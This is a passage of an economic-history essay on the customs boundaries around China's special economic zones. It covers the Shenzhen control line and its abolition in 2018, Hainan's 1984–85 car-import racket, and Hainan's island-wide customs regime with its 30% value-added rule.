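The line's opening was delayed repeatedly. By February 1983, the date had already moved from March to the second half of the year, according to a memo in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *China's economic relationship with Hong Kong* (1983). Trial operation started on 1 August 1984 and full operation on 1 April 1986. By then the line was 84.6 kilometres long, with 17 checkpoints and 23 openings for farmers whose fields lay on the other side.

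The barrier's final cost is uncertain. Early settlers told the South China Morning Post (*The Shenzhen story, from fishing village to thriving metropolis*) that it was 90 million yuan. That is less than half of Cao's estimate but three times what Beijing had budgeted for infrastructure.

### Checking goods

Officers at the line inspected goods to stop smuggling and checked people to stop illegal crossings into Hong Kong, according to the Shenzhen Municipal Government's *Cancellation of the Shenzhen Special Economic Zone control line* (2022).

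The General Administration of Customs' *对进出经济特区的货物、运输工具、行李物品和邮递物品的管理规定* (1986) set detailed rules for goods, vehicles, luggage and mail entering or leaving the four zones. It set three levels of tax on imports for use inside a zone.

| Imports for use in the zone | Duty |
|---|---|
| Machinery, materials, fuel and goods vehicles for construction and production, and reasonable amounts of office equipment and transport for an organisation's own use | None |
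| Goods whose import the state restricted | Full rate, unless for the importer's own use |
| Everything else | Half rate within an annual quota, full rate above it |

The half rate reduced the incentive to smuggle. If a radio costs 100 abroad and the full duty is 100%, it sells for 200 inland. With no duty in the zone, a smuggler could buy it there for 100 and gain 100 by getting it across the fence. At half duty, it would cost him 150 and he would gain only 50. But the half rate was less generous than the 1981 programme, under which almost everything was to enter duty-free once the boundary was ready.

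The rules banned reselling imported goods inland unless the state made an exception. Factories could send their own products inland with approval, paying duty only on the imported parts, as at Shannon. If the seller couldn't identify those parts and their cost, customs charged duty on the whole product. For the water pump with the imported motor, poor records would raise the duty from 10 to 25, the amount due under India's standard rule.

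Much of this enforcement happened away from the fence. Trading companies and factories had to register with customs and report regularly on how they had used, sold or stored their imports. Customs could station officers inside a factory, which had to give them free office space. Transport firms registered their vehicles and drivers.

Goods coming into the zone from inland also needed a customs declaration. Traders had been bringing Chinese products to Shenzhen to export them outside official channels, and Beijing wanted the zone to concentrate on industry rather than this trade.

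### Checking people

Under Guangdong's rules of March 1986, the documents travellers needed depended on where they lived, according to the Shenzhen Municipal Government's *Remembering the Shenzhen frontier permit* (2022). Residents of the zone carried a resident card, and mainlanders who worked there carried a temporary residence card or a border pass. Other mainland visitors needed a border pass naming Shenzhen as the destination. People who lived beside the line had a separate permit to use its footpath openings.

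To get a border pass, a worker needed a letter from a factory and then had to apply to the county police. The pass was generally valid for less than a year. At the checkpoint, passengers got off their bus, walked through an inspection hall to show their papers, and boarded again on the other side. Gu and colleagues treat these delays as a burden on the zone's employers as well as its workers, and that burden grew with the city.

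Accounts differ on the main purpose of the checks. The city's archives emphasise stopping people from reaching Hong Kong illegally. Cao had said in 1981 that the main purpose was to stop outsiders from living in the zone, which then had 71,000 inhabitants. That summer, press reports suggested that China wanted to move the Hong Kong border north, but British officials doubted it. They thought the aim was to seal the zone off from the rest of Guangdong and make it easier to travel between the zone and Hong Kong.

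The two purposes fit together because the easier China made it for businesses to cross the first line, the more reason it had to control who could get near it. The same border pass served both purposes. Hong Kong also had an interest in that control. Its officials warned in 1986 that weakening the separation between Hong Kong and the zone would probably cause a rapid rise in legal and illegal immigration, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Relations between Hong Kong and China* (1986).

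### What still got through

The system had obvious weak points. Under the plan described in the 1983 memo, customs officers would help staff the six major crossings, but the city police alone would staff 13 small ones. Exempting goods from duty when they were for an organisation's own use also invited fraud, since a company could import a vehicle duty-free and sell it inland. This had already happened on a large scale with Hainan's car imports by the time the 1986 rules came in.

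In 1992 and 1993 workers renewed or added eight kilometres of the fence, replacing wire mesh with steel, and built 15 kilometres of foundation wall. That suggests people were getting through or under the original, although ordinary wear could also explain some of the work. The city's published history of the line gives no seizure figures for the years before or after 1986, so we can't tell from it whether smuggling fell.

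### Did the wall make the experiment possible?

CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster, says the line was a practical necessity because the zone needed a boundary to show where imports were duty-free. Gu and colleagues similarly say that the wall turned the zone from an administrative label into something officials could enforce. This explanation is right about goods, but much less so about the zone's other rules.

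| Rule in the zone | What kept it inside |
|---|---|
| 15% income tax | The firm's registration and accounts |
| Land use on special terms | The location of the land |
| Labour contracts | Approval of the firm and its hiring |
| Duty-free machinery and materials | Stock records, factory inspections and the fence |
| Low-duty consumer goods | Mainly the fence and checks on people leaving |

Shannon and Mauritius had shown that customs officers could supervise factories mostly by checking their books. Shenzhen was harder to supervise because ordinary people lived there and could buy imported goods. Kaohsiung had banned residents partly for this reason. The fence mattered most for the privileges that extended beyond the factories.

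The stronger claim is that the wall made the experiment politically possible by reassuring opponents that whatever happened in Shenzhen would stay there. The timing gives this some support, since the State Council approved the fence only months after the conferences of early 1982, while it was restraining Guangdong's other powers. A divided leadership could evidently agree on a fence, which offered critics more control without requiring reformers to close the zone.

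But the zone had already been operating for nearly two years, so the fence can't have been a condition for starting it. The fence was also on the agenda before Chen Yun's commission attacked the zone. It may have helped the zone survive, though *From Public Critique to Secret Assistance* credits support within the Politburo Standing Committee. To show that the fence mattered as much, we would need evidence of a critic who relented because of it. Shenzhen's remoteness probably did more to reassure people at first, since it was there from the beginning and cost nothing.

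The fence also didn't address Chen Yun's deeper worry about capitalism. Customs officers could stop a lorry full of televisions, but they couldn't stop a factory manager in another province from copying a labour contract. The CUHK Bulletin reported in 1985, before the line was fully in operation, that contract labour had already spread from Shenzhen to many parts of the country.

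## Hainan: the car imports of 1984–85 and the customs line of 2025

Hainan had no fence because some 20 kilometres of sea separate it from the mainland, but the sea did little to keep imported goods on the island. In 1984 and early 1985, officials used Hainan's import privileges to bring in huge numbers of foreign vehicles, televisions and video recorders, and sold many of them on the mainland. In 2025 China made the whole island a separate customs area, scrapping tariffs on most types of goods arriving from abroad and putting customs controls on goods leaving for the mainland.

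### Import rights without a zone

In the early 1980s Hainan was a poor part of Guangdong province with nearly six million people. It was not yet a special economic zone, but it had some of a zone's privileges. Funke (1986), in *Das Sonderverwaltungsgebiet Hainan*, traces them to a 1981 provincial decision, which Beijing confirmed and widened in 1983.

Under the 1983 rules, Hainan could approve its own imports of equipment and materials for the island's farms and factories, and these came in duty-free. It could also spend the foreign currency that Beijing let it keep on scarce consumer goods for residents and tourists, including 17 types whose import the state normally controlled. Most consumer goods were taxed at half the usual rate, but the 17 controlled types were taxed in full, so the island's only advantage with those was permission to import them.

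The rules banned anyone from selling these imports elsewhere in China. Hainan's second line in 1984 was therefore a resale ban and a sea crossing, and it depended heavily on the officials who approved the imports.

### Other provinces' dollars

Hainan had permission to import but very little money to pay for imports. By Funke's figures, exports through Haikou, its main port, were only about $40 million in 1984. Some local governments elsewhere in China had dollars to spare. According to *Relations between Hong Kong and China 1985*, a British Foreign and Commonwealth Office file, Beijing had greatly expanded local authorities' freedom to keep and spend foreign exchange in 1984. Hainan's officials combined these governments' dollars with their own import rights.

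1. They approved imports of vehicles and appliances, which the rules allowed for use on the island.
2. They obtained foreign exchange from other local authorities, reportedly through deals that were not all legal.
3. The goods landed in Hainan on the island's favourable terms.
4. Sellers shipped them to the mainland, where such goods were scarce, and made large profits. Funke reports that the People's Liberation Army apparently provided some of the sea transport.

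Some invented prices show why everyone involved wanted to take part. Suppose a car costs $5,000 abroad, or 14,000 yuan at an official rate of 2.8 yuan to the dollar. Hainan buys the dollars from another province at 5 yuan each, so it pays 25,000 yuan for the car, which it then sells on the mainland for 45,000. The province that supplied the dollars gets 11,000 yuan more than it would have at the official rate, and Hainan makes 20,000 before tax and transport. The risk of seizure normally reduces a smuggler's expected profit, but here the officials who should have stopped the trade were organising it.

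| Step | Legal status |
|---|---|
| Importing goods for use on the island | Legal under the 1983 rules |
| Buying foreign exchange from other authorities | Reportedly illegal in part |
| Importing far more than the island could use | Hard to square with the purpose of the rules |
| Reselling the goods on the mainland | Illegal under the 1983 rules |

The last of these was less clear-cut at the time than it looks in the table. In 1984 a Hainan official said that the highest level of government had allowed the island to resell imports anywhere on the mainland. The profits would pay for its development and replace grants from the finance ministry. Guangdong's party secretary later called the same profits illegal. Funke notes that official statements contradicted each other, at least for a while, so local traders may honestly have believed that the ban no longer applied. If the Hainan official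 was right, somebody senior had quietly opened the second line without changing the written rules. His claim does not prove this, and he had an obvious motive for making it.

### What the totals count

Published totals for the affair differ slightly. Michalk repeats an allegation, in an account of the island's development, that the racket involved more than 89,000 cars, 2.86 million televisions and 252,000 video recorders, together costing over $1.5 billion. Another estimate puts the vehicles alone at $1.5 billion between January 1984 and March 1985, about 43 times the island's original foreign exchange quota. That implies a quota of roughly $35 million, close to what Hainan earned from exports in a year.

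If the vehicles alone cost $1.5 billion, the 89,000 vehicles averaged almost $17,000 each. That is a lot for the mid-1980s, even with luxury saloons among them. If the total instead covers all the goods, and a television cost $150 and a video recorder $300, the appliances account for about $500 million and the vehicles averaged about $11,000 each. These appliance prices are guesses, but they make it more likely that the $1.5 billion covers all the goods and that someone later attributed it to the vehicles alone.

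The number of televisions is also suspicious, since it comes to almost one for every two people on the island. The totals probably include orders that officials had approved but suppliers had not yet delivered.

We also cannot assume that all 89,000 cars reached the mainland. Funke puts the value of the goods resold there at about 3 billion yuan. At the official exchange rate of early 1985, imports worth $1.5 billion would have cost about 4.2 billion yuan before any markup. A good part of the goods must therefore have stayed in Hainan or never arrived.

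### Beijing closes the trade but keeps the privileges

The affair became public in mid-1985, while China's foreign exchange reserves were falling fast and its leaders were retreating from some of their wider plans for opening. Lei Yu, who headed Hainan's government, lost his job. Michalk reports that Beijing prosecuted officials, strictly limited funds for joint ventures and imported technology, and raised import duties by as much as 80%.

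Raising duties on the island narrows the price gap by increasing island prices, rather than lowering mainland prices as a national tariff cut does. If a car sells for 20,000 on the mainland and costs 10,000 in Hainan, a new island duty of 80% brings the local price to 18,000 and cuts the smuggler's margin from 10,000 to 2,000. Re-sealing the zone this way can work without extra guards, but it also takes away most of the benefit that island buyers who broke no rules got from the privilege.

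Funke describes a dilemma for the leadership. The affair had shown how easily people could abuse Hainan's privileges, but withdrawing them would have stifled an economy that had just begun to attract investors. Foreign partners put $120 million into joint projects on the island in 1984, far more than in all the previous years since 1980. Beijing therefore kept the policy. In 1988 it went further and made Hainan both a province and a special economic zone.

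The punishments thus fell mainly on resale and the officials behind it. Writing in 1986, only a year later, Funke thought a repeat was unlikely because the scandal would keep everyone alert, but such vigilance tends to fade.

### A customs area the size of a province

The June 2020 plan for today's free trade port aimed for island-wide customs operations by 2025, and they began on 18 December 2025. Caixin's *Hainan to Launch Closed Customs Operations for Free Trade Port* (2025) uses the usual Chinese term, "closed customs operations", which can mislead foreign readers because China closed the island only towards the mainland and made it more open to the rest of the world.

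A tariff line is one entry in a country's customs schedule, such as a particular type of pump. Huld's *How Companies Can Leverage the 30% Added Value Rule in Hainan* reports that the number of lines that can enter Hainan free of tariff rises from 1,900 to about 6,600, or 74% of the total. The other 2,323 lines make up a negative list of goods still subject to the normal tariff, including many farm products and raw materials, clothing, and vehicles and vehicle parts. Beijing has therefore kept the normal tariff on vehicles, the type of goods that caused the trouble in 1984. The 74% is a share of tariff lines, so the tariff-free share of Hainan's imports by value may be different.

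According to Mondaq, a legal commentary site, the first line has eight ports and the second has ten. A container of machine parts from Germany enters Hainan through one of the eight. If its owner sends it on to Shanghai, it has to leave through one of the ten, where import taxes are normally due.

The zero tariff covers only businesses, public institutions and some non-profit bodies in science and education that the provincial government has put on a list. Before the launch, these importers had to use the goods themselves. Trivium China's *Hainan Free Trade Port to launch independent customs in December* (2025) reports that they can now transfer the goods within the island. But according to China Briefing's *Hainan to Launch Independent Customs Operations Dec 18*, a listed firm that transfers goods to an unlisted firm or a private individual has to pay the import taxes it had avoided.

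So a hotel may be able to import a refrigerator tariff-free, but a family in Haikou can't buy the same one on those terms. Besides the line around the island, there is a second line around the listed firms, similar to the one around each certified factory in Mauritius. This second line spares customs officers the problem they had in Shenzhen, where ordinary residents could buy low-duty consumer goods and take them elsewhere. It should also prevent large stocks of untaxed televisions from building up in local shops.

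### The 30% rule

Hainan's exemption for firms in encouraged industries depends on how they calculate the value they add. Under the rules that the General Administration of Customs issued in July 2025, the test is

(*P* − *M* − *D*) ÷ (*M* + *D*) × 100% ≥ 30%,

where *P* is the price of the product when sold to the mainland, *M* is the cost of the imported materials, including freight and insurance, and *D* is the cost of materials bought within China, without value-added tax. The firm can subtract approved materials made in Hainan from *D*. Because the formula divides by the cost of materials, a firm that just passes has added about 23% of the final price.

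For example, a Hainan factory might make a pump from an imported motor costing 100 and mainland parts costing 100, and sell it for 250. It has added 50 to materials worth 200, or 25%, so it fails. If it buys 20 worth of those parts from an approved Hainan supplier instead, *D* drops to 80 and the result is 70 ÷ 180, or 39%. The pump now enters the mainland free of tariff, although the factory does the same work as before. Firms therefore benefit from building up suppliers on the island as well as from doing more work themselves.

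The factory could also pass by charging 260 for the original pump, since 60 is exactly 30% of 200. A firm that sells to its own branch in Shanghai can set that price more or less as it likes, so customs officers have to check prices as well as materials. Firms keep electronic accounts, and officers spot-check the declared value added and the goods' prices, classification and origin.

Several factories working on bonded materials (imports on which nobody has yet paid duty) can combine the value they add. Suppose one factory buys a material for 100, processes it and sells it for 115, and another finishes it and sells it for 135. Each adds less than 18% to what it paid, but together they add 35% to the value of the original material, so the product qualifies.

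Some goods don't qualify for the exemption, however much value is added to them. Relabelling, repacking, diluting, shelling and simple cutting don't count as processing. The exemption also excludes products subject to tariff quotas, anti-dumping measures or retaliatory tariffs. CTILS's *Hainan FTP* (2025) adds that a finished product is excluded if even one of its materials is subject to such a measure, even if the product itself is not. Even for goods that qualify, value-added tax and any consumption tax are still due.

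China introduced the rule in stages. The General Administration of Customs began in July 2021 with the bonded port at Yangpu, where firms had to earn more than 60% of their revenue from encouraged industries. PwC's *海南自由貿易港における加工付加価値が30%以上の貨物に対する関税免税政策の範囲拡大* (2023) describes how the trial spread to two bonded zones in Haikou that December, and a year later to selected industrial parks outside the bonded zones. The 2025 version covers the whole island, drops the revenue test and gives credit for materials made in Hainan.

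This counts as extension. The trial may well have persuaded officials to relax the conditions, but it can't be why they decided to create the island-wide customs area. They had set that goal a year before the first firm at Yangpu could use the rule.

### The first results

Nearly all the figures on Hainan's performance come from the authorities that run the port, often by way of state media.

| Official measure | Period | Figure |
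|---|---|---|
| Zero-tariff imports | 18 December 2025 to 30 June 2026 | 3.44 billion yuan |
| Mainland sales under the 30% rule | 18 December 2025 to 31 May 2026 | 580 million yuan |
| Tariffs saved on those sales | 18 December 2025 to 31 May 2026 | 30.25 million yuan |
| Duty-free shopping by travellers | 18 December 2025 to 31 May 2026 | 20.34 billion yuan |
| All imports and exports of goods | January to September 2026 | 285.44 billion yuan |

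The import figure comes from the port authority's GlobeNewswire announcement (2026), and the next three come from Xinhua's *Hainan FTP sees zero-tariff imports surge 120 pct* (2026). The total for the first nine months, almost 50% higher than a year earlier, comes from *China expands foreign business access at world's largest FTP*, a Xinhua article reprinted by Mehr News.

The new tariff regime directly explains little of the growth in total trade, the most impressive of these results. Up to the end of May, Hainan's trade in goods was about 61 billion yuan higher than in the same period a year earlier. Zero-tariff imports grew by about 1.4 billion yuan, roughly 2% of that increase. Firms may have moved their trade to Hainan for other reasons connected with the port, such as its 15% company tax, or because they hoped to use the tariff exemptions later.

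The reported growth rates are also hard to reconcile. Xinhua reports that zero-tariff imports were up 120% by 31 May, while the port authority reports a rise of only 53.6% by 30 June. Both can be right only if Hainan imported about 1 billion yuan of such goods in June 2025, nearly as much as in the previous five and a half months. One very large purchase that month could explain this, or the two sources may be comparing different sets of goods.

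Few firms had used the zero tariff by the summer. Bloominglobal's *China's Hainan FTP launches island-wide customs clearance* reports that the province had approved 5,011 organisations shortly before the launch. By the end of June, only 93 had declared any zero-tariff imports.

Mainland sales under the 30% rule look small too. Travellers spent 35 times as much in the duty-free shops over the same five and a half months, and firms saved only about $4.4 million in tariffs. Bloominglobal puts sales during the trial stage at 11.08 billion yuan by September 2025, an average of about 220 million a month, which is about twice the average after the launch. Bloominglobal is a weaker source than the customs service, and a few large processors could have dominated the trial, so the comparison doesn't prove that the wider scheme has done worse. Official reports that compare the port only with the previous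 year omit the comparison with the trial.

Individual firms may gain much more than these averages. In Xinhua's *Hainan FTP's first month of island-wide special customs operations boosts economic vitality* (2026), the chairman of a pearl company says that his tax burden fell from about 52% to 26%. The article also describes a coffee company that imports Colombian beans, roasts them in Hainan and avoids an 8% tariff when it sells them to the mainland.

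Two economists at a university in Suzhou, Linjia Zhang and Haili Wu, are more cautious in Huld's article. Zhang advises companies to move particular stages of production to Hainan and keep their main factories on the mainland. Wu thinks firms with heavy equipment should wait until the island has better infrastructure and suppliers. This is advice for investors, and neither economist measures what the port has done for Hainan's economy.

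Global Times' *Hainan FTP law implementation yields positive results* (2026) reports that an inspection team from the national legislature found steady progress at the port and noted that Hainan had introduced 60 supporting regulations. The legislature had itself passed the law it was inspecting, so its approval is weak evidence that the policy has worked.

### Shoppers and smugglers

Travellers' shopping is by far the largest of these duty-free channels, and the goods cross the second line legally. Anyone leaving Hainan for the mainland can buy duty-free goods up to an annual limit, which has been 100,000 yuan since 2020. The 2020 rules from the General Administration of Customs require the shopper to show identification and travel details. The shop sends the record to customs in real time, and the shopper collects the goods in the departure area and carries them off the island. Online buyers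 must pay for their own orders.

These checks make it harder for a dealer to hire dozens of travellers and use up their allowances, but they don't let customs see what happens to a handbag after its buyer lands in Shanghai. In the first month of the new regime, 745,000 shoppers spent 4.86 billion yuan, or about 6,500 yuan each. Most people evidently leave most of their allowance unused, and an organised reseller would want to use the rest.

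The port authority reports that since 2025 officials have passed on 2,863 leads about illegal activity and investigated 1,494 unregistered or illegally operated vessels. It doesn't give the value of the goods or the number of convictions, or separate the resale of duty-free goods from ordinary smuggling. The count also starts well before the December launch. A rise in leads could mean more smuggling or better policing, so the figures don't measure how many goods cross the customs line illegally.

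The interest in vessels makes sense because Hainan has more than 1,500 kilometres of coast, and the ten official ports control only the traffic that passes through them. In 1984 the army's ships carried goods across the strait. Customs and the local authorities now share responsibility for the parts of the coast where no legal cargo should land.

### What other places have copied

The port authority counts 188 institutional innovations, 43 of them copied nationwide, which sounds like evidence that Hainan's free trade is spreading. Its announcement doesn't list the 43, but it describes the latest six cases.

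One is a management system for the second-line ports, and another tracks who holds zero-tariff goods. The others cover faster clearance, coastal policing, joint quarantine checks, and a ship registry that combines 33 government services into one process. None of them cuts a tariff, but several make the boundary work better. A mainland province with no second line would have little use for the port management system, though quicker inspections and simpler registration could be useful anywhere.

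In January 2024 the General Administration of Customs also introduced a 30% rule, with almost the same formula, for Hengqin, a zone next to Macau. It covered firms there in general, not only those in encouraged industries. Customs officials could draw on two and a half years of Yangpu's trial, though the Hengqin rules cite Hengqin's own development plan. Both zones are walled off, and a factory in an ordinary mainland city can't use the rule to avoid the tariff on its motors.

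National ministries announced further measures for Hainan in the autumn of 2026, including permits for foreign doctors and easier entry for remanufactured goods into the mainland's pilot free trade zones. The measures simplify the paperwork for those goods but do not lower the import tariffs and taxes due when they enter the zones.

### Why free trade behind a stronger line

| | 1984–85 | Since December 2025 |
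|---|---|---|
| Vehicles from abroad | Allowed in for use on the island | Generally pay the normal tariff |
| Consumer goods for residents | Most taxed at half the usual rate | Import taxes due once goods reach private buyers |
| Factory goods for the mainland | Imported equipment and materials could not go | Free of tariff with 30% value added, otherwise normal import taxes |
| Main control | A ban on resale | Ten ports, electronic accounts and coastal patrols |

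Freer trade in Hainan requires a stronger boundary with the mainland, mostly because of tariffs. Each tariff that Hainan drops and the mainland keeps creates a price gap at the second line, so the more Beijing frees trade on the island, the more there is to smuggle. In 1984 Beijing gave Hainan more freedom to import and relied on a written ban to keep the goods on the island. In 2025 the increase to 6,600 tariff-free product categories took effect on the same day as the island-wide second line, and only then could listed firms trade those goods freely among themselves. Beijing had similarly planned in 1981 to establish a clear boundary around Shenzhen before letting nearly all imports in duty-free.

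The line also protects China's position in trade disputes. Suppose China retaliates against an American tariff by putting an extra tariff on American chemicals. If the 30% rule covered them, a company could process the chemicals in Hainan and send them to the mainland tariff-free, which would weaken the retaliation. That is presumably why customs excludes such goods even when a factory has added plenty of value.

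China also has a diplomatic motive for the customs line. Suzuki (2025), in *China chases economic rally with giant Hainan free trade port*, calls the island a litmus test for a reform that Xi Jinping wants to present as proof of China's commitment to free trade. The New York Times (2026) compares the project with the early reform era, when China tried bold policies in a few places and spread those that worked, but finds that Xi has shown little interest in changing the country's high tariffs. Walling off Hainan lets him offer foreign companies freer trade while still protecting mainland producers.

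Beijing could eventually lower national tariffs to Hainan's level, which would leave little duty to collect at the second line. Nothing it has announced so far suggests that it will. Under the present policy, the government has more reason to guard the ten crossings as the port gets busier.

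## Shenzhen, 1984 to 2018: how the rules spread and the wall came down

In April 1984 Beijing decided to open fourteen more cities on terms similar to Shenzhen's, two years before the controls on the zone's inland side were fully operating. The fence therefore never confined the rules that mattered most to foreign investors. Those rules spread along the coast and then inland, with a sharp retreat in 1985, while the fence stayed up to control goods and people. The zone's rules reached the whole city in 2010, and Beijing abolished the inland control line in 2018.

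### Fourteen cities, then four

Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, visited Shenzhen and Zhuhai from 24 to 29 January 1984 and Xiamen in early February, according to China Daily's *Today in History* (2011). He wrote in a visitors' book that Shenzhen's development and experience proved the zone policy correct. Two years earlier, critics had cited smuggling in their attacks on the zones, so his endorsement mattered greatly.

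In *Make a Success of Special Economic Zones and Open More Cities*, a talk to a few senior colleagues on 24 February 1984, Deng praised the speed of construction, which he put down to paying builders by results. He singled out the Shekou industrial district, whose managers could spend up to $5 million on their own authority. He had also heard that public order was better and that people who had slipped off to Hong Kong were coming back because there were jobs. He gave no figures for exports, profits or new technology.

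He then suggested opening more ports, such as Dalian and Qingdao, with policies like those of the zones but without calling them zones. Avoiding the name may have helped, since Chen Yun had said in 1981 that China should not add to its four zones.

Officials met in Beijing from 26 March to 6 April 1984. Our China Story's *China's symposium on some coastal cities held in Beijing* gives the meeting's theme as studying Deng's opinions and how to attract foreign capital and technology faster. Eight port cities sent representatives. Deng had suggested opening two port cities, and the government opened fourteen, plus Hainan. The stated agenda covered how to carry out his suggestion, but not whether the zones had worked.

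The rules that spread from Shenzhen to the 14 coastal cities were mostly about tax and equipment, and they didn't require a fence in either place. Foreign firms that set up in the cities' new development zones, outside the old urban districts, paid 15% income tax, as in Shenzhen. Joint ventures could import machinery and building materials duty-free. In November, the State Council's *Provisional Regulations for Special Economic Zones and 14 Coastal Cities* (1984) set out tax reductions for both the special economic zones and the cities.

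This was a big extension. Shenzhen had started with farms and villages, whereas the fourteen cities produced 23% of China's industrial output and 40% of its exports in 1984. But the extension covered only foreign investors, and the state firms that made most of that output stayed under the old rules.

Problems also appeared quickly. Local governments had more freedom to import and to spend foreign currency, and the Foreign and Commonwealth Office noted that Beijing had much less control over imports than before. Hainan's car imports were part of a much wider boom, and China's foreign exchange reserves fell 35% in nine months, from $16.7 billion at the end of September 1984 to $10.85 billion at the end of June 1985.

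Beijing raised import duties, added a new tax on imports, held back payments and delayed expensive projects, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office. In July 1985 it announced that it would concentrate on four of the fourteen cities. Dalian, Tianjin, Shanghai and Guangzhou kept their infrastructure programmes, and the other ten had to scale theirs down. A chronology in the Office's files attributes this to the weak performance of the zones and cities, the loss of reserves, and too much spending on unproductive projects. Shenzhen's government banned local sales of certain goods made in the zone, and some foreign investors responded by cutting production and staff.

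This only partly reversed the opening. Beijing had lost control of spending, so it restricted spending and left the ten cities officially open. According to informal reports, it had already eased the currency controls on Shenzhen and Zhuhai by late June.

### Shanghai and the southern tour

The next big extension came in April 1990, ten months after the army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests. The central government announced that it would develop Pudong, the largely rural area across the river from central Shanghai, and offer investors there tax terms like those of the zones. The leadership wanted to show foreign investors that China still welcomed them.

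Deng thought the move was overdue. In *Remarks Made During An Inspection Tour of Shanghai* (1991), he said the leadership had chosen the first four zones mainly for their geography. Shenzhen was next to Hong Kong and Zhuhai was close to Macau, while Shantou and Xiamen had family ties with emigrants overseas. The leadership had not considered Shanghai's "intellectual advantages". Its choice made sense if the aim was to attract money from Chinese communities abroad, but it made the zones a poor guide to how the same rules would work in a city without such connections.

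By January 1992 Deng was 87 and had given up his official posts. Other leaders had wanted to slow the reforms since 1989, and he travelled south to argue against them. Deng (1992) said that growth in Shenzhen and Zhuhai had exceeded his expectations and made him even more confident. The tour changed no rules, but it shifted the advantage to the reformers. Later that year Beijing extended the coastal cities' terms to cities along the Yangtze, on the land borders and in the interior, and in October the party made a "socialist market economy" its official goal.

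The evidence was better than in 1984 because the zones had by then grown for more than a decade. But it was still mostly a visitor's impression of a fast-growing city, and he had staked his reputation on that city's success.

### From point to surface

Chinese officials call this way of spreading a policy "proceeding from point to surface", and the political scientist Sebastian Heilmann built an account of Chinese reform around the phrase. A local government tries something new, often with protection from a leader in Beijing. Central officials then decide which trials to stop and which to promote as models for other places. Finally, they turn the ones they like into national rules. Heilmann (2008), in *Policy Experimentation in China's Economic Rise*, calls this process "experimentation under hierarchy".

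In December 1987, for example, Shenzhen auctioned the right to use a plot of land for 50 years, although China's constitution banned the sale or lease of land. In April 1988 the National People's Congress amended the constitution so that land-use rights could change hands, and other cities took up the practice. The four months between the auction and the amendment were long enough to show that buyers would pay and that the central government would tolerate the sale, but far too short to show whether auctions led to better use of land.

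Officials picked the sites, gave them money and attention, and judged the results themselves, so this kind of selection was not a controlled test. Heilmann finds that experiments worked best in sectors where political elites could benefit from supporting new kinds of business, but largely failed to provide social goods, which needed public supervision and strict enforcement by the central government. A zone's rule might therefore have spread because it worked, because it suited the officials who had to adopt it, or both. For example, a low tax rate for foreign factories suited local officials because the factories brought jobs and revenue they could take credit for.

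The process has become more centralised under Xi Jinping, who came to power in 2012. *A Supplement to Heilmann's "Experimentation Under Hierarchy"* (Tsai and Lin, 2022) argues that the central government now does more at every stage, from starting and designing trials to evaluating them and drawing national rules from them. Its example is a campaign to promote start-ups. The State Council issued guidelines in March 2015, and provinces then adapted them to the role Beijing had given each one. Fujian used them to attract young people from Taiwan, paying those with doctorates up to 300,000 yuan, while Guangdong sought to attract high-technology companies. Beijing could then use the provinces' feedback to revise its rules.

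Shenzhen worked in the opposite order in 1980, when Luo Jinxing signed his housing deal months before the zone had any regulations. Hainan's 30% rule fits the newer pattern, because the national customs service wrote it, tried it at one port and then widened it. A trial Beijing designs is easier to copy, since it already looks like a national rule. But it is less likely to produce something Beijing hadn't thought of or didn't allow, such as the land auction.

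Tsai and Lin's evidence comes from one policy in two provinces, and they cite other scholars who think Beijing always had more control than Heilmann's account implies. But *Institutionalized trial and error* (Liu and Huang, 2025), which draws on China's experimental zones for rural reform, also describes a turn towards experiments governed by formal rules.

### The rules converged before the fence came down

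| Year | Difference in rules across the line | The fence and its checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Low tax, special land and labour terms, and cheaper imports inside | Full operation, with border passes |
| 1992–93 | Similar tax terms spreading to other cities | Workers replace wire mesh with steel |
| 2003 | Tariffs falling after China joined the WTO | An ID card is enough to apply for a one-year pass |
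| 2005 | Little change | Ordinary travellers can enter with an ID card |
| 2008 | One national income tax, with the zone's low rate being phased out | Checkpoints stay |
| 2010 | Zone covers the whole city | Fence stays "temporarily" |
| 2013 | No formal difference | 16 checkpoints still slow traffic |
| 2018 | No formal difference | State Council abolishes the line |

China joined the WTO in December 2001. Its terms of entry applied WTO rules to the whole country, including the special economic zones. They also required China to charge normal import taxes on foreign goods that entered the rest of the country through the zones, which on paper made the second line an international obligation.

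At the same time, the fence became less necessary because China's average tariff fell from about 43% in 1992 to 15% in 2001 and just under 10% in 2010. The invented car costs 10,000 in a zone and 1,000 to smuggle out. At a 43% tariff, smuggling it is profitable unless customs catches about 23% of the cars. At 15%, catching about 4% is enough to remove the profit, and at 10% there is no profit to remove. Tariffs on real cars stayed above the average, but most goods became much less profitable to smuggle.

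China joined the WTO mainly to gain access to foreign markets, and the zones' record was only part of the background. Heilmann's *Experimentation under Hierarchy* finds a similar pattern in the reform of state-owned companies. Years of trials had weakened old interests and got officials used to new methods, but broad reform began only under outside pressure, including the WTO talks and the Asian financial crisis. Ireland and Mauritius also merged their two sets of rules under outside pressure.

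The income tax converged in a different way. Before 2008 the standard rate was 33%, and many foreign-invested firms in the zones paid 15%. The National People's Congress replaced this with a single rate of 25% so that Chinese and foreign companies would compete on equal terms. The zone's rate then rose in yearly steps until it reached 25% in 2012. Ireland and Mauritius had given all companies something close to the zone's low rate, but China chose a rate between the two, so a factory in an ordinary inland city paid less than before and many in Shenzhen paid more. High-technology firms could still get a 15% rate anywhere in the country, based on their type of business rather than their location.

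The remaining difference between the two sides was mainly local law. Shenzhen had been able to pass its own zone regulations since 1992, but these applied only inside the fence, even though the same city government ran both sides. In 2010 the State Council enlarged the zone to cover the whole city, about six times its original area. Gu and colleagues list its reasons: the two sides had developed unevenly, the zone was short of space, and it was hard to govern one city under two legal systems. The zone's growth had helped cause all three problems, but the State Council was responding to them rather than announcing the result of an experiment.

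The authorities had gradually relaxed the checks on people. In 2003 they stopped asking for a factory's letter with each border pass application, exempted some groups altogether, and abolished various certificates and fees for vehicles. By 2005 most people could get through with an ordinary ID card.

Commuters still had to queue at the line's 16 land checkpoints, which in 2013 handled more than 1.1 million vehicle crossings a day, or about 69,000 each, and 5 million crossings by people. Residents joked that even heroes struggled to get past the one at Meilin. Shenzhen Daily's *Shenzhen to remove outdated boundary around economic zone* (2018) says that after 2010 the line existed "in name only" and that its officers moved to other border units over the following years. That may be a fair description of the law, but the queues continued after 2010.

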